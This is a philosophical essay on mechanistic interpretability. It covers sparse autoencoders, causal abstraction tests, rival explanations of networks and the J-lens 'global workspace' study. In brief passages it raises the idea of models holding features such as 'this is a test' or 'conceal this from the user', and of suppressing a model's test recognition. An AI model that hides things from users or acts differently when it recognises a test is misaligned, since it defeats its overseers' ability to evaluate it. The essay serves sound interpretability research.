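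A large language model resembles these toy models in some respects and not in others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* discusses a similar case, in which billiard balls serve as a model of a gas. The balls' masses and velocities represent those of the atoms, their colours represent nothing, and nobody yet knows whether some of their other properties represent anything. In the toy network, the weighted sums and the ReLU have counterparts in real networks, while the independence of the features is a simplifying assumption, since features of real text often occur together. Whether the polygons have a counterpart is unknown. Elhage and colleagues thought them almost too elegant to be true and probably in part a peculiarity of the toy model. They had shown that superposition is possible and when it is beneficial, but thought it very unclear what carries over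 to real networks.

### Exact activations and inferred features

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out that researchers can record every activation in a network exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and change any number inside the network. Few other sciences have such access to what they study. Yet Ayonrinde and Jaburi call features "unseen entities" that researchers must posit, as physicists posited subatomic particles.

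The triangle shows that even exact records of activations may not determine which features are active. If feature 1 is at (1, 0) and feature 2 is at (−0.5, 0.87), activating both gives (0.5, 0.87), which also has length 1 and lies halfway between them. A researcher who records (0.5, 0.87) could conclude that features 1 and 2 are both active, or that the network has a further feature at 60 degrees and only that one is active. In the toy network she knows the answer because she made the inputs, but nobody has that knowledge about a language model. In any dispute about features, "the activation is 0.5" is therefore an observation statement, while "feature" remains a theoretical term.

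The term "feature" is hard to define. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. If a feature is any function of the input, then a mixture of "cat" and "car" is as much a feature as "cat" is. If a feature is a property that people understand, the definition excludes anything a protein-folding model has learned that chemists do not yet recognise. They preferred a third definition, that a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, though they admitted that this is slightly circular. This definition also makes "feature" a disposition term like "soluble", because it depends on what would happen under a test condition, and it may be impossible to train a network large enough to run the test.

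They also noted that whether a representation counts as linear depends on what one takes the features to be. This is a weakness in the theory, because a defender could say that a feature with no direction was not really a feature. To test the theory, researchers have to decide in advance what the features are, or derive predictions that do not depend on that choice.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

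A sparse autoencoder turns the activations x into a much longer list z, most of which is zero, and then tries to rebuild x from it:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc),  x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Each entry of z is called a latent, and the matching column of W_dec is its direction. Training adjusts both matrices and both lists of constants to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty on active latents, where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the latents' absolute values and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Many newer designs drop the penalty and limit the number of active latents directly. TopK, for instance, keeps only the k largest. Researchers then look at the texts on which a latent is most active, or have a language model look at them, and give the latent a name such as "legal terminology".

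The formula doesn't refer to meaning or to how the network later uses its activations. The penalty can even favour the wrong answer. If features 1 and 2 of the triangle almost always occur together, a single latent at 60 degrees reconstructs their sum as well as two latents would, at half the penalty. The autoencoder has constructed this latent, even though the latent describes the activations perfectly.

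### Tests with known answers and random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested four autoencoder designs on artificial data built from known features in superposition, so any failure to recover the features would count against the autoencoders rather than the theory. They mixed 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each autoencoder the right number of latents and the right sparsity. When all features were equally common, the TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The other three designs recovered almost none (3 out of 3,200 in one case), though they still explained about two-thirds of the variation in the data. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43 per cent and the others between 7 and 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most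 common.

Nobody knows the correct features of a real network, so researchers use indirect measures of an autoencoder's quality. Korznikov and colleagues tested those measures by training autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, while holding some of the autoencoders' parts at or near random values.

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction: share of variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
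| Interpretability: how well a latent's description predicts when it is active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing: how well single latents identify a topic or language | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing: changing one fact about a thing and leaving the rest alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The "random" baseline that came closest to full training still left a lot of room for learning, because its latents' directions could turn by up to 37 degrees from a random start (a cosine of at least 0.8). When the directions could not move at all, the explained variation fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6, so training clearly matters for these two measures. But probing accuracy at one setting was 0.70 with or without trained directions. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match any given topic by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the measures rather than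 a judgment on autoencoders.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on the open Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A language model then described 100 latents from each autoencoder and used the descriptions to predict where the latents would be active. For the largest Pythia model, the prediction scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. In a control that fed the network fresh noise in place of each word, the scores were close to chance.

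A network with random weights has learned nothing about language, but Heap and colleagues suggest that text already has a sparse structure, which even a random network may pass on. For both trained and random networks, the autoencoder could then be describing real structure in the text rather than what the network has learned. This does not count against the theory, but it means that interpretability scores are not evidence for it. One difference was that the latents became less tied to single words in the deeper layers of the trained models, but not in those of the random copies. One would expect this if the trained networks were building up more abstract features.

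### Agreement between autoencoders

If networks have features and autoencoders find them, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in the seed, the number that sets the random starting values. For autoencoders with 131,000 latents trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, a Meta language model, only 30 per cent of the latents were shared across seeds. They conclude that an autoencoder's output is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of the features the network truly uses.

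This result looks the most like evidence against the theory, but because of the Duhem–Quine problem, it may be evidence only against the instrument. Agreement between autoencoders is also an imperfect sign that they are correct, since two can make the same mistake. Paulo and Belrose found TopK autoencoders less consistent than the older penalty-based design, yet TopK was the best design at recovering Korznikov and colleagues' artificial features.

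Autoencoders may disagree because some features are crowded into a small part of activation space, an explanation that preserves much of the theory. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) describes a test with 100 artificial features, 80 with directions spread through the whole space and 20 confined to a single plane. Autoencoders with different seeds recovered the 80 almost every time, but a latent for one of the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. They recovered the plane itself much more consistently, even though they found different directions within it. If real networks are like this, researchers can make reliable claims about some regions of activation space without identifying the individual features in them. Someone who wanted to suppress a model's recognition of tests might then do better to suppress a whole region than a single direction.

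Lack of data may also explain some of the disagreement. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small samples with one trained on the activations for 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words). For Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents that closely matched rose from 2 per cent with 5 million tokens to 29 per cent with 50 million. The autoencoders trained on smaller samples already reconstructed activations almost as well as the full one, so good reconstruction does not show that more data would leave the latents unchanged. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that autoencoders trained on ever more data end up with the same latents, but the proof assumes that a single best set exists, which is the point in dispute.

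### A case for the theory

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, try to derive that assumption. They postulate that each input activates at most K features out of a much larger number, and that the activations determine which ones. They then prove that any other set of features that describes the activations exactly must use at least as many features at once as the true set does, and that a set with fewer features in total must sometimes use at least twice as many.

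The proof requires every combination of K features to occur, in varied enough proportions. In the triangle example, a latent at 60 degrees can replace features 1 and 2 only while they occur with equal strength. If they occur in all proportions, their mixtures fill the sector between the two directions, and no finite number of latents, each used alone, can cover it. Under this condition, whether a researcher has found a feature or constructed one is a matter of fact. Real text probably does not fully meet the condition, because some features almost always occur together and others never do. When one feature implies another, as "dog" implies "pet", Peng and colleagues can prove only that the right texts activate each latent, not that its direction is unique.

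They also prove that an autoencoder too small to hold every feature should recover the most common ones first, provided its sparsity is set correctly. They tested three resulting predictions using autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which are networks that turn a whole text into one list of numbers.

- Latents in a small autoencoder should reappear in every larger one. About 70 per cent of the latents in an autoencoder of 4,096 had a match in all five larger sizes.
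- Autoencoders trained on different texts should share latents. Between 26 and 59 per cent matched, compared with a median of 1 per cent for principal components, an older method of finding directions.
- A large enough autoencoder should contain both broad and narrow features. Recovery of both was best at the two largest sizes.

The last prediction answers an earlier objection, that no level of detail seems to be the right one because broad latents "split" into narrower ones as autoencoders grow. Peng and colleagues found, for example, that a latent for words beginning with "a" split into latents for "ab", "ap" and so on in a medium-sized autoencoder, but reappeared alongside the narrower latents in the largest one. The splitting disappeared when they let the smaller autoencoders use more latents at a time, so it may largely be caused by poor settings.

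These predictions could have failed. But 70 per cent of 4,096 latents is fewer than 3,000, or about 2 per cent of the largest autoencoder's list, so most of that list could still change with the seed. A match required a cosine of only 0.7, which allows directions 45 degrees apart. The tests also covered only two embedding models, not the inner layers of a chatbot. A good control would be to repeat the tests on networks with random weights. If latents persist there too, the persistence comes from the structure of text rather than anything the network has learned.

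These results suggest that autoencoders find common features fairly reliably, but that many of their rarer latents are constructions that depend on the random seed, the sparsity setting and the amount of data. This is a problem for safety research because features such as "this is a test" or "conceal this from the user" may well be rare in an autoencoder's training text.

Other researchers challenge the theory more directly because they think some features are not single directions. In some networks, the representations of dates or colours lie along a curve or surface, called a manifold. Peng and colleagues reply that a small set of single-direction features can trace out such a shape if their strengths are correlated. They show that this works for dates and colour codes, but if both descriptions fit the same activations, the fit is no reason to choose either. The manifold view would gain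 support if it led to better predictions of the effects of changing the activations than treating each feature as a direction does.

### Probes and other alternatives

Korznikov and colleagues cite several negative results, including a comparison that Google DeepMind's interpretability team published in March 2025. The team compared ways to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request that were missing from the training examples. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activations fitted to labelled examples, was nearly perfect even on the new kinds of request. Probes that could use only a few of an autoencoder's latents did distinctly worse on the new kinds. Training the autoencoders on chat data closed about half the gap. The team decided to deprioritize basic research on autoencoders.

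This result counts against sparse autoencoders but slightly favours the linear representation hypothesis. A linear probe works only if a direction in the activations separates harmful requests from harmless ones, as the hypothesis would lead us to expect. The probe's success does not show that the network uses that direction.

Peng and colleagues argued in an earlier paper that autoencoders should be used to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known ones. This is reasonable because a probe needs labelled examples, so a developer can build one for harmful requests but not for a motive that nobody has thought of. An autoencoder might find a candidate for such a motive. Since a convincing description of a latent proves little, the developer would then have to test the candidate on new examples, as she would test a probe.

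Other researchers use transcoders instead of sparse autoencoders. A transcoder learns to predict the output of part of a network from that part's input, so its latents describe a step in the computation and not just a state. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) argues that transcoders are more interpretable, but partly random autoencoders also score well on interpretability, and Korznikov and colleagues did not run their checks on transcoders.

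When feature directions overlap, some connections between features may reflect only the overlap and play no useful part in the computation. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), at Anthropic, say in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that they studied attribution graphs mainly to avoid such connections. An attribution graph traces how a network arrived at its output for one input, so it doesn't explain the network as a whole. The graphs' nodes are still features, so a researcher who relies on a graph needs to change those features inside the network and check that the output changes as the graph implies.

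## Causal abstraction: when an explanation of a network is correct

If changing a feature changes the output, the feature matters. Explaining a network usually means going further and describing the procedure it follows, such as "add the first two numbers, then add the third". But a network could always get the sum right by following a different procedure, so correct answers don't show that the explanation is correct. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) sets out a formal standard for judging such explanations. By this standard, an algorithm correctly explains a network if researchers can match the algorithm's variables to parts of the network so that intervening on a variable and intervening on its matching part have corresponding effects. Two papers from 2025 showed that many conflicting explanations can pass tests based on this standard, and that some can pass even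 on networks that have learned nothing.

### Matching an algorithm to a network

Geiger and colleagues treat both the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that fixes its value given the values of others. In a network the variables are activations, and researchers know every rule exactly but lack an account that a person can follow.

An alignment map connects the two models. It assigns each variable of the algorithm its own group of activations, and it includes a function that translates the state of the group into a value of the variable. No activation belongs to two groups, and some may belong to none. Let τ be the resulting translation of the whole network's state into values of the algorithm's variables. The algorithm is then a constructive abstraction of the network if

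τ(network after intervention i) = algorithm after intervention ω(i)

for every intervention i on the network that has a counterpart ω(i) in the algorithm. In other words, a researcher can change the network and translate the result, or translate the change and make it in the algorithm, and she should end up in the same place.

The usual test is an interchange intervention. The researcher runs the network on a source input and records the state of one group of activations. She then runs the network on a base input, replacing that group's activations with the recorded state. Because the recorded state comes from a real input, the algorithm determines what it should mean, whereas an arbitrary list of numbers might not correspond to anything in the algorithm. Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Stanford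 AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that a network can answer every question correctly and still have imperfect IIA. IIA concerns internal causes, which Borsboom's account of validity requires and ordinary accuracy doesn't measure.

Researchers can check every swap if the network is small enough. Geiger and colleagues built such a network by hand for a task with two pairs of shapes, in which the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The algorithm compares the shapes within each pair, then compares the two results. Each of the four positions can hold one of three shapes, which gives 81 possible inputs. There are therefore 6,561 combinations of base and source inputs for swapping one intermediate result, and 531,441 for swapping both. The network and the algorithm agreed on all of them.

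Trained networks are harder, because they spread most variables over many activations that also serve other purposes. Geiger's group therefore developed distributed alignment search, which rotates the activation space into new coordinates, swaps some of them, and rotates back. Researchers train the rotation until the swaps produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts, so they are fitting the map to the hypothesis they are testing.

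### A network that adds three numbers

Suppose a network receives three numbers, a, b and c, and always outputs their sum. A researcher hypothesizes that one internal state carries a + b and that the network adds c later. To test this, she runs the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), but replaces that state with its value from a run on a source input, (4, 5, 7). If she is right, the replacement value is 4 + 5 = 9, and the network should add 3 and output 12. If the state carries b + c instead, the replacement value is 5 + 7 = 12, and the network should add 1 and output 13.

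| What the state carries | Its value in the source run | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | – | 6 |
| a | 4 | 9 |
| b | 5 | 9 |
| c | 7 | 10 |
| a + b | 9 | 12 |
| a + c | 11 | 13 |
| b + c | 12 | 13 |
| a + b + c | 16 | 16 |

An output of 12 would rule out b + c. But an output of 13 would not distinguish b + c from a + c, because a and b both rise by 3 between the two inputs. A source of (2, 4, 7) would be better, because the three numbers then rise by 1, 2 and 4, and each row of the table has a different predicted output.

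One successful swap could be luck, so the researcher needs many. If each number runs from 1 to 10, there are 1,000 inputs and a million pairs of base and source. Suppose the state really carries b + c. The a + b hypothesis then gives the right output only when a and c change by the same amount from base to source, which happens in 6.7 per cent of pairs. Its IIA would be 0.067, compared with 1 for the true hypothesis.

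Even an IIA of 1 doesn't show that the network has already added a and b. A state that stored the two numbers separately would also pass all million swaps, because each swap would bring both numbers across. The definition allows this, since an alignment map may translate many states into one value, such as both (4, 5) and (3, 6) into 9. To find out whether the network had done the addition, a researcher would have to swap a smaller part of the state and see whether she could change a without changing b.

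Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ran this kind of experiment on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers. They first trained it to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without error. The hypothesis that a state carries the full total had perfect IIA at every layer. Yet GPT-2 had not added anything in the early layers, since the researchers could swap each of the three numbers separately up to layer 4 and could swap only the total by layer 11.

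In between, a + b fitted better than b + c or a + c, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so at b it can use a but not c. No partial sum fitted completely, and the network seems to represent different quantities for different inputs. Pîslar and colleagues therefore built an explanation that applies different algorithms to different inputs and leaves some inputs unexplained. Covering more inputs makes such an explanation stronger but usually less accurate, while an explanation with no internal steps is perfectly accurate but has no content.

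The adder example is thus an idealisation. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), an earlier paper from Geiger's group, assumed complete success for a hypothetical adder but had only partial success in its experiments on networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. It therefore looked for the largest set of examples on which the algorithm held exactly.

### Many explanations of one network

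Researchers who find an algorithm with a high IIA tend to call it the explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the tests guarantee only one explanation. They used networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be built from simpler logical steps in many ways. One way is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first.

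The team followed two strategies. In the first, researchers look for a circuit, a part of the network that gives the right answers when they remove everything else, and then work out what its neurons compute. The team found 85 circuits that reproduced XOR perfectly, with an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, or 45,543 in total. In the second, researchers start from an algorithm and look for places in the network where it passes interchange interventions. The team listed 56 algorithms for XOR and tried only two. Both passed, and the team found 159 ways of matching them to the network with an IIA of 1.

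Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

These counts probably exaggerate the conflict. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, but a network might compute the same thing twice. Duplication does not as easily explain why two different algorithms both succeed. XOR is also an unusually easy test to pass because, apart from some added noise, it has only four inputs and so 16 pairs of base and source, compared with a million for the adder. The team's results suggest that richer behaviour reduces the number of possible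 explanations, since networks trained on several logical functions at once had fewer, although the decline levelled off after four functions. But the problem remains on larger tasks. In a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the team found 3,209 circuits in the last few layers alone.

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites a similar case, in which two research teams studied the same algorithmic task and produced explanations of the same model that both looked valid but contradicted each other.

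Philosophers call this contrastive underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits two or more rival theories equally well. Unlike the Duhem–Quine problem, it arises even when every prediction succeeds. Méloux and colleagues compare the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but predict the same measurements.

Physicists are comfortable with both versions, and perhaps interpretability researchers could likewise accept more than one explanation of a network. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute in which critics of distributed alignment search argued that its swaps can activate normally dormant pathways. Part of the defence was that the explanations still let people predict and control the network. This is a fair answer for someone whose purposes the tests already cover. It is less reassuring to someone who wants to know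 how a network will behave on untested inputs, because rival explanations that agree on every test so far may give different predictions there.

### Alignment maps that do the computing

A rotation is a simple kind of alignment map, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require maps to be simple. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under five assumptions, if researchers may use any reversible map, then any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network, as tested by interchange interventions.

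- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No layer loses any information about the input.
- In every layer, some state of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough parts, in the right order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues argue that these assumptions are reasonable for language models, though a few may hold only approximately.

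The adder shows why the result is plausible. Suppose the later layers use only a + b and c. By the second assumption, all three numbers can still be recovered from the state, so a complicated enough map can rewrite the state in new coordinates, one of which is b + c. The researcher replaces that coordinate with the 12 from the source run. The altered coordinates must then be turned back into activations, and the third assumption guarantees that there is a state for which the network outputs 13. The b + c hypothesis passes because the map adds b and c, although the network never does.

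The theorem doesn't show that anyone could find such a map from limited data, or that it would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues tested this by training maps and measuring IIA on held-out examples. In a small network that compared two pairs, IIA fell sharply in the third layer with rotations and similar linear maps. Earlier researchers had read this pattern as a sign of where the network held each intermediate result. With non-linear maps, which were themselves small neural networks, IIA was nearly perfect at every layer. It still exceeded 80 per cent for one algorithm when the network's weights were random. For another algorithm, which copies the first input and then does everything else in one step, IIA stayed at about 50 per cent with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think their maps were too small for this algorithm.

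Further experiments used Pythia language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm identifies the repeated name and chooses the other. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but non-linear maps also aligned the algorithm with the smaller models. Before any training, they reached an IIA of 100 per cent on models of every size. The theorem assumes that the network can do the task, so it does not cover the results for models that cannot.

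### What could justify restricting the maps

Researchers could rule out such maps by allowing only linear ones, but they would then miss any variable that a network doesn't encode linearly. There is an engineering reason for networks to give each variable its own direction, as the linear representation hypothesis claims they do, but Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that some variables are encoded in other ways. If researchers also allow nonlinear maps, they have to justify a limit on how complex the maps can be. This choice is the dilemma in the paper's title. Researchers who used probes had the same argument about how complicated a probe could be before it merely memorised the answers, and they never settled it.

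Putnam raised this problem before it came up for neural networks. He argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that if states can be matched freely, even a rock runs any program. The standard answer was that a rock lacks the right counterfactual behaviour, because if its earlier state had been different, it would not have gone on to the right state. Interchange interventions test this kind of counterfactual, but Sutter and colleagues show that passing such tests is not enough when the matching is unrestricted. The debate about computation has continued alongside the technical work. Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard state their position in the title of their paper *How causal abstraction underpins computational explanation*, which is cited in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026).

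I think calibration is the best justification for restricting the class of maps. Physicists trust a thermometer partly because it gives the right reading in melting ice, and researchers can similarly try a class of maps on networks where they know the answer. They should be able to use it to find the algorithm in a network built to follow that algorithm, but not in a network with random weights. Sutter and colleagues' results for the largest Pythia model suggest that linear maps do well on the second test. The IIA of linear maps rose roughly as the model learned the task and was close to perfect only at the end of training, while the IIA of eight-layer maps was nearly perfect throughout. This justifies using linear maps as a test for that task, but it doesn't imply that all networks represent everything linearly. A class of maps that passes on one task may fail on another.

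Researchers who train a network themselves can also use interchange intervention training, described by Stanford AI Lab. They choose in advance which state should carry a + b, then train the network so that swapping that state has the right effect. This leaves much less room to fit the map to the hypothesis afterwards, but it doesn't help with a model that somebody else has already trained.

Restricting the maps to a well-justified class would not solve the other problem, because a researcher may still have to choose between explanations. Méloux and colleagues matched algorithms directly with sets of neurons, without any rotation, and found 159 perfect alignments.

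### What counts as a mechanistic explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of a mechanistic explanation and their list of explanatory virtues might help with this choice. The definition has four conditions, each of which would exclude some accounts of the adder.

| Condition | What it requires | An account of the adder that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Model-level | The explanation concerns the network, not the system around it | "A calculator program corrects its answers" |
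| Ontic | It refers to real things inside the network | "It adds the way a careful pupil would" |
| Causal-mechanistic | It traces the steps from cause to effect | "Activity in layer 6 correlates with a + b" |
| Falsifiable | It makes testable predictions | "It adds somehow, whatever the swaps show" |

The a + b and b + c hypotheses both meet all four conditions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call such explanations valid, meaning only that they are the right kind of explanation. The b + c hypothesis remains valid in this sense even after a swap gives 12 and refutes it.

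The ontic condition does not clearly exclude Sutter and colleagues' elaborate maps, because it sets no limit on how much computation can be used to get a coordinate from the neurons. A coordinate that appears only after eight layers of extra computation hardly seems like a real thing inside the network, but a rotated coordinate also has to be computed from the neurons.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also define a standard of correctness called explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer, so matching the output is not enough. They argue that each network has a single ideal explanation, its "ur-explanation", which the others approximate. If they are right, at most one of Méloux and colleagues' thousands of explanations can match it exactly, but the available tests can't identify which one, if any, because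 all of the explanations passed.

### Whether the virtues can choose

Explanatory virtues are properties of explanations that Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard as reliable signs of truth. They draw these virtues from four traditions in the philosophy of science and define most of them mathematically. For example, the accuracy of an explanation E is P(x | E), the probability of the data x that researchers already have, given E. Its fruitfulness is the probability of new data, given E. Accuracy is enough to decide between a + b and b + c, because a swap that gives 12 is very improbable if b + c is right.

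Some of the other definitions need care. Co-explanation measures how much better an explanation accounts for observations together than one at a time:

log [ P(x₁, x₂ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) P(x₂ | E)) ].

Suppose two swaps both come out as they would if the state carried a + b. The vague hypothesis "the state carries either a + b or b + c, with equal chances" gives each result a probability of one half. It also gives both together a probability of one half, because the first result settles the second. This joint probability is twice the product of the separate ones, so the hypothesis has a co-explanation of one bit. The exact hypothesis that the state carries a + b gives every result a probability of 1, so its co-explanation is zero. The vague hypothesis therefore scores higher on co-explanation, though it is less accurate overall. Co-explanation is a reason to prefer an explanation only if everything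 else is equal.

When rival explanations fit equally well, Ayonrinde and Jaburi give most weight to simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary. Simplicity would count against Sutter and colleagues' maps if the researcher treated the map as part of the explanation, because an algorithm that needs an eight-layer network to connect it with the activations would then be a very long explanation. But different measures of simplicity, such as the number of things an explanation posits and the length of its description, can rank explanations differently. In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, simplicity did not single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues ask whether it would be reasonable to reject an entirely different explanation because it uses one more node.

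Preferring the simpler explanation can also mislead. In GPT-2's early layers, the hypothesis that the state carries the total passed every test that swapped the chosen coordinates, and it posits only one quantity, while the correct explanation needs three. A researcher who ran only those tests and preferred the simpler explanation would have concluded that GPT-2 had already computed the total when it had not yet started adding. Pîslar and colleagues avoided this mistake by also testing for the separate numbers.

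An explanation is hard to vary if small changes make it worse. For a measure of complexity k, Ayonrinde and Jaburi require it to be at a local maximum of

log P(x | E) − k(E).

This condition works well against patches. Someone could protect the a + b hypothesis from a failed swap by adding "except when a is 7", but the exception is worthwhile only if it improves the fit by more than it adds to the complexity. However, the condition compares an explanation only with similar ones, so two quite different algorithms for XOR can each be at a local maximum. If they fit equally well, choosing between them again depends on simplicity.

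Fruitfulness is the most useful of the three because researchers have to collect new data to judge it. If one explanation predicts the results of new swaps better than its rivals, the explanations no longer fit the data equally well. But if they make the same predictions for every new swap, they are equally fruitful.

An explanation has a further virtue, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call nomologicity, when it appeals to general principles about neural networks. One such principle gives a reason to prefer a + b to b + c in GPT-2 that does not depend on the swaps. Any network that reads from left to right has access to a and b before c, so one would expect it to add them first. Researchers could also use this principle to make predictions about longer sums and test them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think current methods neglect such principles, along with simplicity and the ability to unify separate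 observations. Of the four methods they compare, they consider compact proofs promising. In this method, researchers use an explanation of a network to prove guarantees about its performance.

The virtues therefore help researchers choose between rival explanations mainly by adding evidence, either from new swaps or from principles that hold for other networks. Simplicity alone is a weaker guide, though researchers could test how often it picks the right explanation on networks whose algorithms they already know. When rivals remain tied, a researcher can still report what they have in common. For example, if she cannot tell whether a state holds a + b or holds a and b separately, she can say that it holds enough to determine their sum and that replacing it changes the output accordingly.

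## The claim that language models contain a global workspace

In July 2026, Anthropic published evidence that language models contain a "global workspace", a term from a theory of consciousness in the human brain. "Workspace" gets its meaning from the other things that theory posits, such as separate brain modules. A language model may not have those, so the word may not keep its usual meaning when applied to one. By contrast, "adds" keeps its usual meaning when researchers say that a network adds three numbers.

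*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes a small set of internal representations that a model can report and reason with, alongside much more processing that it cannot report. The paper's experiments support this description well, but it is less clear that "global workspace" is the right name for this arrangement.

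### Global workspace theory

The cognitive scientist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988. As Dehaene and Naccache (2026) summarise it in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, his starting point was that the brain contains many specialised processors, for example for vision and movement, which work quickly, in parallel and largely independently. In the theory, conscious access selects one piece of information and broadcasts it to all of these processors, so that any of them can use it. People can report what they are conscious of because the broadcast reaches the processors that produce speech.

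Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux turned this into a theory about neurons. In their version, neurons with long fibres amplify the selected information, keep it active and spread it across the cortex. About a quarter of a second after a picture appears, brain activity either jumps to a strong, widespread state, which they call ignition, or dies away. The same barely visible picture sometimes causes ignition and sometimes doesn't. The workspace can also handle only one thing at a time, so people busy with a task can fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit.

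Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on its result and published their responses as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In one, Patrick Butlin and three colleagues reduce global workspace theory to four conditions: the system has specialised modules, the workspace has limited capacity, its contents go to all the modules, and what enters next depends on what is already there. The neuronal version of the theory adds ignition, feedback loops that keep information active, and neurons dedicated to the workspace.

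### How Anthropic defines the J-space

Language models of this kind keep a list of activations for each token, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. The model uses the final layer's list to score every token that could come next. Gurnee and colleagues' method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures how a small change to the list at an earlier layer would affect the final one. If h(ℓ, t) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t, the lens for layer ℓ is the matrix

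J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t),

where the average covers 1,000 prompts, every token t in them, and every t′ from t onwards. Multiplying J_ℓ by the matrix that turns final activations into scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving the activations along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to write "spider" then or later.

The averaging matters because a direction might favour "spider" in one prompt for reasons specific to that prompt. If it favours "spider" across many prompts, the model is more plausibly ready to mention spiders whenever they become relevant.

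The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so combinations of these directions could produce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of points they can reach by adding together a few of the directions, usually no more than 25, with non-negative weights. In effect, the J-space covers the model's features that a single token can name. The team mostly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, repeated the main experiments on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and ran some analyses on Opus 4.6.

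### What reading and changing the J-space showed

Some of the experiments only read the J-space. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" was the top word in the readout partway through the word "crookedly". When they told it to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared, followed by "seven" in later layers.

The researchers also changed the contents of the J-space to test whether the model uses them, in a way similar to an interchange intervention. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers 8 without mentioning a spider. When the researchers swapped the strengths of "spider" and "ant" and left everything else alone, the model answered 6. On 50 similar questions, the swap produced the predicted answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent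 in Haiku 4.5.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the rest of the activations would have worked just as well. They located the unspoken step without the J-lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied it, and split the result into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside explained only 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer on 61 per cent of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder changed the answer on 28 per cent, and on only 6 per cent when the researchers held the related J-space values fixed, so most of the remainder's effect passed through the J-space. This is the strongest evidence in the paper because it compares the J-space with an alternative instead of only showing that changing the J-space has an effect.

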